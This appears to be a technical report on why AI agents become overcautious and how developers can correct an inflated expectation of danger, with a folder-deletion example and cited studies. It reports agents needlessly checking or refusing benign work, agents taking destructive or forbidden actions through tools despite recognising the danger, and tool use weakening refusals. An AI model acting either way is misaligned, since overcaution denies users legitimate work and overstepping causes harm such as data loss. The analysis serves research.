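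Some behaviour that looks cautious has other causes. According to the same guide, Fable 5.2 sometimes ends a long task early by listing what remains, offering to continue, or stopping at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. It does this more often at lower effort settings, which make the model think less. Raising the effort setting could therefore reduce some early stops that a developer had mistaken for caution. Refusals can also come from outside the model. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic acknowledges that separate safety classifiers still block some benign uses.

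### Agents that refuse less once they have tools

Several studies have found that a model that refuses harmful requests in conversation often does not refuse them when it has tools. This suggests that caution does not carry over easily from one setting to another.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on harmful requests about images, with and without tools for tasks such as zooming in and reading text. All 11 refused less often with tools. Their refusal rates fell by an average of 5.7 percentage points, with drops ranging from 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 points for GLM-5V-Turbo.

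Takehi and colleagues suggest that the tools' outputs bury the harmful request. Among requests that a model refused without tools, failures became more common as it made more tool calls. This is weak evidence, because a model that is going to refuse anyway has little need to call a tool. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which repeating the original request and image just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6% on average. The content of the tools' outputs seems to have mattered less, since a fake zoom tool that returned the unchanged image produced almost the same failure rate as a real one. If this explanation is right, the models failed to use evidence already in their context, and a higher danger prior would do little to fix that.

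*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on requests from finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had three versions, one for ordinary chat, one for an agent with tools, and one for an agent with tools under added pressure to comply. A program checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected patient data. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to a forbidden action in the version with tools and no added pressure. The wording contributes to this gap, because only the tool versions named specific tools.

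An agent that is reluctant to use tools can still use them unsafely. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, but it was not especially good at recognizing danger. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool for only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B.

Gupta and colleagues also strengthened a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. This almost eliminated unsafe calls, but only at levels that also suppressed benign tool use or degraded the output. The effect resembles a general increase in caution without a better ability to distinguish unsafe calls from benign ones. Compared with a neutral prompt, explicit safety instructions reduced the rate of forbidden actions after a chat refusal from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen3-14B.

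Some caution carries over from text-only refusal training to tool use. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, then measured how often the models called a web-retrieval tool for such requests. Harmful calls became less frequent in three combinations of model and training recipe that preserved benign tool use, though some remained.

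These experiments concern users who ask for something harmful, whereas in the folder example the request is legitimate and the danger is hidden. An agent could comply too readily with malicious requests and still check too many folders, so the results do not rule out an inflated danger prior. They show that caution learned in one setting may carry over only partly to another.

### Reckless actions by recent agents

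Developers also report the opposite of overcaution. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals while aware that the actions were transgressive. Raising the agent's prior probability of danger would not help much in those cases, because it already recognized the problem.

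Anthropic suggests that users of Fable 5 tell the model to confirm that the evidence supports a specific deletion or restart, because a signal that resembles a known failure "may have a different cause". In this case, a superficial resemblance leads the agent to act too soon. The same habit could also cause overcaution if an agent refuses a request because it superficially resembles a dangerous one.

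Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reported that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release its next Astra model because the agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks. In its safety overview of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes that model as significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as causing data loss or making unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and office environments. Fewer destructive actions could mean better judgement or more hesitation, and a developer can tell which only by also measuring how often the agent stops harmless work.

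A low incident rate can also mislead because it could reflect either careful behaviour or few opportunities to do harm. Anthropic's September card, for example, describes incidents in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, all aimed at finishing the user's task. To compare recklessness with overcaution, a developer needs counts of incidents and dangerous situations, and a matching count of safe situations in which the agent held back. AgentBoundary's matched tasks allow this comparison, at least on artificial requests.

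### Rival explanations

#### Surface cues

An agent may have the right danger prior and still give too much weight to a word or other feature. Suppose the word "purge" is equally common in dangerous and safe cleanup requests in deployment, so its likelihood ratio is 1. If it appears in half of the dangerous training scenarios but only 1% of the safe ones, the agent learns a ratio of 50. Now suppose the other evidence about a folder has a ratio of 0.2, which favours junk. If the request contains "purge", the agent multiplies the two ratios to get 10 and checks the folder, which it would otherwise have deleted based on the ratio of 0.2.

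Standard importance weights would not solve this, because they correct only the overall share of danger.

Bianchi and colleagues' results fit this explanation, and so do the new refusals by GPT-4o and GPT-5, which appeared on tasks resembling harmful ones. Nawal and colleagues provide some evidence against its simplest form, in which an alarming topic is enough to stop an agent. They divided 147 harmful requests into a topic, an operation (what the user wants done) and a detail such as "step by step", then neutralized or removed each part. Across seven models, changing the operation altered the rate of tool calls by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with eight for the topic and seven for the detail. But models could also associate the operation's wording with danger, and neutralizing it makes the request less harmful, so the experiment cannot show whether the models understood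 the request or reacted to particular words. The effect also varied widely between models, from −6 to 40 points.

#### Graders that overlook needless caution

An agent also becomes overcautious if checking never lowers its reward. If the folder example had no penalty for checking, checking would earn 0 for every folder, and deleting would earn either 0 or −200. The best policy would be to check every folder that has any chance of holding live data, whether the share of live data in training is 20% or 0.1%.

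A grader that misses most needless checks can have a similar effect. If it applies the penalty to one check in ten, the average penalty is 0.1, and checking is worthwhile when the chance of live data is above 0.05%. An old unlabelled folder has a 0.1% chance of containing live data, so the agent would check it even if the training mix matched deployment.

MOSAIC shows how training could make an agent overcautious. Its reward has no separate term for finishing a task, so needless refusals lower the reward only if the judge rates them less appropriate. If the judge rates a needless refusal and a completed task equally appropriate, training does not favour the completed task. The share of pairs rated equally appropriate rose from about 50% to 75% during training. However, Phi-4's refusals of benign tasks fell sharply, so the judge probably did penalize many of them.

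### A test that separates the explanations

These explanations predict different patterns when a developer plots how often an agent checks against the strength of the evidence for danger. Let L be the likelihood ratio of everything the agent has observed about a folder, and L* the ratio at which it checks half the time. A simple model of an agent whose behaviour is partly random is

$$P(\text{check}\mid L)=\frac{L^s}{L^s+(L^*)^s}$$

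where s measures how sharply the agent distinguishes weak evidence from strong. Plotted against log L, this gives an S-shaped curve centred on log L*. For a well-calibrated folder agent, L* is about 5.

Oversampling without weights lowers L* to L*/k, which shifts the curve left by log k without changing its shape. With natural logarithms, the shift is about 1.8 for k = 6 and 5.5 for k = 250. The table shows the predicted rates of checking for s = 2.

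| Likelihood ratio L | Calibrated agent | Prior odds raised 6 times | Prior odds raised 250 times | No penalty for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (a folder the agent just made) | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 1.4% | 96% | 100% |
| 1 (an old folder with no label) | 4% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 50% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 (a folder with a production label) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

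The last column describes an agent that has fully learned to exploit free checks. An agent that has only partly learned this might check 40% of the folders it has just made. In both cases, the curve is too high at the left end, where a raised prior has almost no effect.

To detect reliance on surface cues, the developer can plot separate curves for plain requests and for requests that contain an alarming but uninformative word. A raised prior shifts both curves equally, while an overgeneralised cue shifts only the curve for requests with the word.

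A developer cannot tell from one curve whether an agent has a raised prior or was trained with a grader that penalizes checks too lightly. If checks carry a tenth of the proper penalty, the curve moves left by log 10, or about 2.3, and keeps its shape. A tenfold increase in the odds of danger would have the same effect. To separate the two explanations, the developer has to train agents at two different shares of danger with the same grader. A lenient grader moves both curves by the same amount, so the distance between them depends only on the shares. If danger makes up 10% of training for one agent and 40% for the other, the odds of danger differ by a factor of 6, and the curves should be log 6, or about 1.8, apart.

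#### Running the test

1. The developer builds folders from clues whose frequencies among live and junk folders are known from a sample of real use. If the clues are independent once the contents are known, their likelihood ratios multiply. For example, a recent access with a ratio of 20 and a temporary-looking name with a ratio of 0.05 give a total of 1.
2. The folders cover likelihood ratios from about 0.001 to 1,000, and each comes with both a plain and an alarming request.
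3. The developer trains several agents at each share of danger, on the same set of scenarios and for the same number of updates. Only how often each scenario appears should change, because new dangerous scenarios would also bring new surface cues.
4. The developer records how often each agent deletes, inspects, checks or refuses, and fits a curve to the results.

A shift smaller than predicted would mean that the agent had learned only part of the change. For example, a shift of 0.9 corresponds to an effective factor of about 2.5 instead of 6. The agent that practiced on more dangerous cases might also have a steeper curve, which would mean that oversampling had made it better at telling live data from junk.

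The developer can check whether the prior persists in deployment by repeating the test in copies of real work sessions. If an agent's curve lies further to the right there than in artificial scenarios, some of its caution appears only in situations that look like tests.

Variation between training runs, as seen in MOSAIC's results, is probably a bigger problem than the number of test episodes. With a known steepness of s = 2, 100 attempts near the midpoint are enough to locate a curve with a standard error of about 0.1, which is small compared with a predicted shift of 1.8.

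#### A rough version using MOSAIC's results

Under the formula above, the odds of checking are (L/L*)^s, so changing the prior multiplies these odds by the same factor at every level of evidence. If refusals follow the same pattern, changing only the prior should multiply the odds of refusing harmful and benign tasks by about the same factor.

Phi-4 comes closest to this pattern. Training reduced its odds of refusal by a factor of about 2.1 on harmful tasks and 3.2 on benign ones, which looks like a general move towards less caution. For Qwen2.5-7B, the odds rose by a factor of 2.4 on harmful tasks but only 1.2 on benign ones, which is consistent with the agent getting better at telling the two apart. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the odds rose by a factor of 1.3 on harmful tasks and 2.0 on benign ones, so most of its added caution was misplaced.

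Across the six repeated Qwen2.5-7B runs, the odds of refusing harmful tasks ranged from 3 to about 16, with no change in the training mix or the grader. With only one run per model, a twofold or threefold change in either direction could easily be due to chance.

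## Correcting an agent's expectation of danger

An agent trained without importance weights on a mix enriched with high-stakes scenarios expects too much danger, and even a correctly weighted agent's expectation becomes wrong when the base rate changes. Developers can sometimes correct either error without retraining from scratch. The correction is simplest when a program outputs an explicit estimate of danger.

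### Dividing the odds by k

Suppose a developer trains a separate network on the enriched mix to estimate the chance that a folder holds live data. By Bayes' rule, the odds it learns are L × q/(1−q), while the right odds in deployment are L × p/(1−p). The likelihood ratio L cancels when we divide one by the other:

$$\frac{P_{\text{dep}}(\text{danger}\mid o)}{P_{\text{dep}}(\text{no danger}\mid o)}=\frac{1}{k}\times\frac{P_{\text{mix}}(\text{danger}\mid o)}{P_{\text{mix}}(\text{no danger}\mid o)}$$

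If the network's estimate is 50%, the odds are 1. Dividing by 250 gives 0.004, or a 0.4% chance of live data in deployment. That is below the 0.5% at which a check becomes worthwhile, so the agent should delete the folder without checking. An estimate of 90% means odds of 9, which become 0.036, or a 3.5% chance, so the agent should check. The agent should check whenever the network's estimate is above about 56%.

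*Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) warns that without this correction, a classifier is more accurate on the oversampled class but almost always less accurate overall. The correction doesn't change the network's parameters, so the network keeps what it learned about recognising live data.

#### Logit adjustment

A logit is the score that a network converts into a probability. With two classes, the difference between their logits is the logarithm of the odds, so dividing the odds by 250 means subtracting log 250, or about 5.5, from that difference. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) studied this kind of shift in image classifiers. The researchers trained on data with rare classes and wanted equal accuracy on every class, so they raised the scores of rare classes, whereas the folder developer lowers the score for danger. *Balanced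 Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) describes how to replace the training frequencies with any desired ones.

The developer can make the adjustment after training or build it into the training loss. To build it into the loss, the developer adds 5.5 to the danger logit while training the network on the enriched mix, then removes this offset before use. The network learns the deployment odds because the offset accounts for the extra dangerous cases in the mix. On a set of images where the most common class was 100 times as frequent as the rarest, the average error per class was 27.2% without adjustment, 22.6% with the adjustment after training and 22.3% with the adjustment in the loss.

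Menon and colleagues advise against using both versions together, because the second adjustment distorts probabilities that are already right. In the enriched mix, a folder with a production label has a 99% chance of containing live data. One correction lowers this to 33%. A second would lower it to 0.2%, and the agent would delete the folder. A developer makes the same mistake by training the network with importance weights and then also dividing its odds by k.

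In *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023), adding balanced sampling to logit adjustment raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 26.1% to 31.4%, but lowered it on common classes from 62.4% to 48.7%. Overall accuracy also fell.

#### When the estimate is wrong

The correction assumes that the network's probabilities are accurate for the training mix. If the network outputs 60% when the right figure is 50%, the corrected estimate is 0.6% instead of 0.4%, and the agent checks needlessly. Menon and colleagues therefore suggest calibrating the network first, for example by dividing all its logits by a constant. Tuning the size of their adjustment has a similar effect, and it lowered the error in the image test from 22.6% to 19.1%.

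A network may also have learned a base rate that differs from the one in its training data. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates the learned rate from the model's average prediction. Using this estimate improved accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points in twelve comparisons with published methods. If the folder network's predictions averaged 10% on the enriched mix instead of 20%, the right divisor would be about 111, and dividing by 250 would make the agent less careful than it should be.

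Dividing the predicted probability of danger won't correct it if dangerous folders look different in deployment than in training. Suppose every live folder in training was opened within the past week, but most live folders in deployment were not. The network learns that a folder nobody has opened for a month is never live, so it gives that folder a probability near zero, and dividing leaves it near zero. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) explains why rare classes are less likely to look the same in training and deployment: a few training examples cannot represent all the variety that appears in use.

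### When the new base rate is unknown

The developer may not know p in the new setting. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, showed how to estimate it from new cases without knowing which are dangerous. Their procedure uses expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard method for data with missing labels:

1. The program starts with the training base rate, 20% in the folder example.
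2. It corrects the classifier's estimate for every new case to the current base rate.
3. It takes the average of the corrected estimates as the new base rate and returns to step 2 until the figure settles.

Suppose the classifier sees only whether a folder has a production label, and 15 of 10,000 new folders have one, as expected at p = 0.001. The estimated base rate falls from 20% to 11%, then 6%, then 3%, and settles at 0.1%. But if junk folders are twice as likely to carry the label in deployment as in training, the estimate settles at about 0.3%.

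Saerens and colleagues tested EM with neural networks trained on equal numbers of two classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, EM estimated 14.7%, while an older method based on the classifier's error rates estimated 18.1%. Adjusting the outputs with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% they reached with the true share. EM's error of 4.7 percentage points had little effect on accuracy there, but it is more than nine times the folder agent's threshold of 0.5%. For dangers this rare, EM is not accurate enough to replace checking a random sample of folders.

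Recent tests on language models also favour labelled data. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, studied models that return probabilities over a list of options. They did not know the base rates behind Jev, a commercial model, so they used its average prediction on a development set instead. They changed the class frequencies in five public datasets. EM reduced Jev's calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech, with no clear effect on the other three datasets. Recalibration on labelled examples reduced the error much further.

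### Why a policy that outputs only actions is harder to correct

An agent trained on the enriched mix checks both an old unlabelled folder and a folder with a production label. After correction, it should delete the first and check the second. The uncorrected agent takes the same action in both cases, so no rule applied to that action alone can separate them.

The probability that the agent checks can't be used as the probability of danger, because an optimal agent is certain to check both when the chance of live data is 2% and when it is 99%. An agent that still acts partly at random may check the labelled folder slightly more reliably, but the developer would have to know how its randomness depends on danger to use that difference for a correction.

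The developer could ask the agent for a probability, but the agent may not base its decisions on the number it gives. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked language models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. The decision helped predict the true diagnosis even once the stated probability was known, so the probability left out some information the model had used. The discrepancy was small for the strongest models. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that models' stated confidence did help predict when they would decline to answer.

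An agent may not act correctly even when it has a useful probability estimate. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost up to 100, and declining to answer scored zero. At a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only if the model is more than 99% confident. The models kept answering almost every question, and telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference.

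A program outside the model did better by applying the optimal threshold to the model's stated confidence and declining to answer when it was too low. On a difficult exam with penalties of at least 10, this raised GPT-5-nano's average score, scaled by the size of the penalty, from −0.69 to almost zero.

A folder agent could use a similar design. When the agent proposes to ask the user about a folder or to delete it, a separate estimator gives the probability that the folder contains live data, and a program corrects that probability by dividing the odds by k. If the agent proposed to ask but the corrected probability is below 0.5%, the program tells it to go ahead without interrupting the user. The program requires a check before the agent deletes any folder whose corrected probability is above 0.5%.

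*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) supports the second half of this design. Its separate verifier criticised agents' proposed actions and made the agents safer without making them less helpful. But a verifier that only blocks dangerous actions does not reduce needless checks.

Keeping the base rate in a separate component also makes it easy to replace. *MoBayes* (2026) does this for medical diagnosis, using a language model for the conversation and a Bayesian program for the reasoning. In a test on 50 cases, the overall score was the same whether the program started from measured disease frequencies or treated all diseases as equally likely. The program asked at least 12 questions before deciding, and the answers provided enough evidence to outweigh the starting probabilities. The base rate matters more for an agent that must decide from only a folder's name and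 age.

### How SAMPLR corrects the training outcomes

SAMPLR, the method that Jiang and colleagues proposed for curricula with hidden facts, corrects the policy itself and needs no explicit estimate from the agent. A curriculum can bring about any situation as often as it likes, but the outcome that the agent learns from follows deployment frequencies. The method works as follows:

1. The curriculum chooses a scenario in which the agent's estimated regret is high.
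2. At each step, the program calculates how probable each possible hidden fact is, given the deployment frequencies and everything the agent has observed so far.
3. It copies the current state into a second simulator and redraws the hidden facts from those probabilities.
4. The second simulator supplies the reward and next state that the program uses to update the agent.
5. The first simulator continues the episode with the original facts.

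For an old unlabelled folder, the redrawn contents are junk 99.9% of the time, so deleting it gives an average reward of −0.2, the same as in deployment. A folder with a production label holds live data in a third of the redraws, so checking is still best.

SAMPLR preserves more of the agent's practice on folders with a production label than plain importance weights do. It trains on each folder at full weight and redraws the contents at the right rate, instead of reducing the folder's influence on training.

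Jiang and colleagues proved that, if training reaches equilibrium, the agent performs nearly as well as the best possible grounded policy in every scenario, including rare ones. Training directly at deployment frequencies guarantees only that the agent's average reward is close to the best possible. At p = 0.001, an agent could unnecessarily lose 20 in reward in every dangerous episode, and its average reward would fall by only 0.02.

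The method requires known deployment frequencies and a simulator that the program can reset to a chosen state. Both are plausible for an agent working in a simulated file system, since a program can copy the files and change the contents of folders the agent has not opened. Keeping the copy consistent is harder. For example, if the agent has read a log showing that a nightly job uses a folder, the redrawn contents have to agree with that log.

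#### The fruit-choice task

In the first experiment, the agent crossed up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors on the way, and then ate an apple or a banana. Only one fruit was correct, and the agent had no way to see which. The apple was correct 70% of the time, but a correct apple earned 3 points and a correct banana earned 10. Always choosing the banana is therefore best, averaging 3.0 points against 2.1 for the apple.

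An uncorrected curriculum kept changing which fruit was usually correct, because this maximised the agent's regret. The agent trained on it did not settle on the banana. An agent trained on randomly drawn levels saw each fruit be correct at the right frequency, but it struggled to get through the rooms, and its average score levelled off at about 1.

The solution, which Jiang and colleagues call naive grounding, was to let the curriculum choose the rooms while drawing the correct fruit at its true frequency. The agent learned to cross more rooms and to choose the banana. SAMPLR is identical to naive grounding in this task because the hidden fact affects only the final reward.

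#### The black-ice task

The two methods differ when hidden facts affect what happens during the task. In the second experiment, the agent drove a simulated car on tracks where any section could have invisible ice, on which the car couldn't accelerate or brake. On average, about 6% of a track's sections had ice, but the rate varied from track to track. SAMPLR resampled the ice on the sections ahead based on how much ice the car had already crossed. For example, if 10 of the 20 sections crossed so far had ice, the expected rate ahead would be about 31%.

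Each agent then drove on Formula 1 tracks that were longer and more complex than those in training. The table shows average scores over ten training runs.

| Share of icy sections | Random sampling at true frequencies | Uncorrected curriculum | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the true distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
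| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR gave the agent more practice on ice than the other methods did, with almost no loss of performance under ordinary conditions. The comparison with naive grounding is the most useful here for judging whether rare skills survive at natural frequencies. Both agents learned from outcomes at the true frequencies and did equally well on the true distribution, but at 40% ice SAMPLR scored 195 and naive grounding 75. Only about one track in 2,100 has that much ice in the experiment's true distribution, so the average score there hardly reflects the difference.

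The experiment did not directly test whether oversampling makes an agent overcautious. Under the uncorrected curriculum, the agent saw too little ice, because tracks without ice allowed higher scores and therefore more regret. Its score of 543 is evidence that training on the wrong mix does harm, but it was probably too optimistic about ice, whereas a folder agent that has seen too much live data would be too pessimistic. The second simulator also calculated the probabilities of ice exactly, which a developer with only an approximate model of real folders could not do.

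### A final phase on the natural mix

A developer without such a simulator could train on the enriched mix first, then finish with scenarios at their deployment frequencies. This corrects the policy without requiring an explicit probability. If the final scenarios come from real work, it may also weaken the agent's reliance on false clues such as placeholder text.

The agent may forget its rare skills, since 20 natural batches contain only about five live folders with a production label. Models in experiments by Shen, Milani and colleagues lost skills in a similar way.

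The final phase may also fail to remove the unwanted caution. If an agent checks old folders 99.9% of the time, about 97% of groups of 32 attempts contain only checks. Those groups provide no training signal for GRPO, so the developer may have to force some deletions in the simulator for the agent to learn that deleting usually earns more reward than checking.

Classifiers can benefit from a change of emphasis late in training. Menon and colleagues report results for a schedule that begins with ordinary training and later gives rare classes more weight. Its error on a large collection of wildlife photographs was 32.0%, compared with 33.6% for the logit-adjusted loss, but it did slightly worse than that loss on two smaller datasets. Because the schedule ends with more weight on rare classes, these results don't show whether a skill survives a return to natural frequencies.

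A better final phase would still show rare observations often, but each would carry the same chance of danger as in deployment. For example, a tenth of episodes could show a folder with a production label, and a third of those folders would hold live data. Old unlabelled folders would hold live data one time in 1,000. Twenty batches would then include about 340 labelled live folders instead of five, and the best action for each kind of folder would be the same as in deployment. The developer should test the rare skills separately before and after this phase, because average reward would barely change if the agent lost them.

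### Stating the base rate in the prompt

A developer could instead tell the agent that about one in 1,000 old folders holds live data. This doesn't change the agent's parameters, so it should keep its rare skills, and the developer can edit the figure when usage changes. However, the agent may not use the figure correctly.

In Ding and colleagues' toy problem with three boxes, Qwen3-8B chose far better when the prompt stated the probabilities, which is encouraging. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) found that prompting agents to quit in risky or unclear situations made them substantially safer. Those prompts make an agent more cautious, however, whereas an agent trained on an enriched mix usually needs to become less cautious.

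Zeng and Zhang's *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) gives reason to doubt that the change would be the right size. They gave a model the same evidence about an intensive-care patient but varied the prior risk that the patient would need a ventilator. Raising the prior from 10% to 90% raised the model's estimate by an average of 26 percentage points. If the evidence had favoured neither outcome, Bayes' rule would have required a rise of 80 points. A smaller rise could be reasonable, however, because the prompt presented the prior as the model's own earlier assessment of the patient, which may overlap with the new evidence. More worryingly, the estimates rose consistently with the prior in only 70% of cases.

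A base rate may correct the agent's expectation better when written as a count ("one folder in 1,000") than as a probability ("0.1%"). *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) summarises research in which people often neglected base rates given as probabilities but did better with counts. *CogBias* (2026) cites evidence that counts also reduce this neglect in language models.

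Training could teach the agent to use the stated frequency of danger. The developer would vary how often old folders contain live data, from 0.1% to 20% for example, and state the true frequency in every training prompt. The best policy would then be to check old folders when the frequency is 20% and delete them without checking when it is 0.1%. The agent would still get plenty of practice with live data, and the developer would state the measured rate in deployment. This depends on the agent responding to the stated frequency, and the experiments with stated penalties give reason to test that before relying on it.

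### Tuning on feedback from deployment

User feedback reflects real folders and their real frequencies, but users notice needless checks more readily than lost folders. Suppose they report only one loss in ten. Deleting a folder with a likelihood ratio of 20 causes an average loss of about 4, which exceeds the penalty of 1 for checking, so the agent should check. But the reported loss averages only 0.4, so an agent tuned on these reports would learn to delete the folder without checking. It would still check folders with a production label, for which the reported loss averages about 7. Tuning on this feedback would therefore remove the needless checks on old folders, but also some necessary ones.

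The agents in Plaut's experiment kept most of their caution through later helpfulness training. This somewhat eases the concern that agents will forget the caution they need, but unwanted caution could persist in the same way.

Using the feedback to recalibrate a separate danger estimator is probably safer than updating the agent directly. The agent's parameters stay fixed, so a month without any live folders cannot erase what it learned about handling them. Iqbal and colleagues' results suggest that labelled examples are valuable for recalibration if they come from a random sample of folders.
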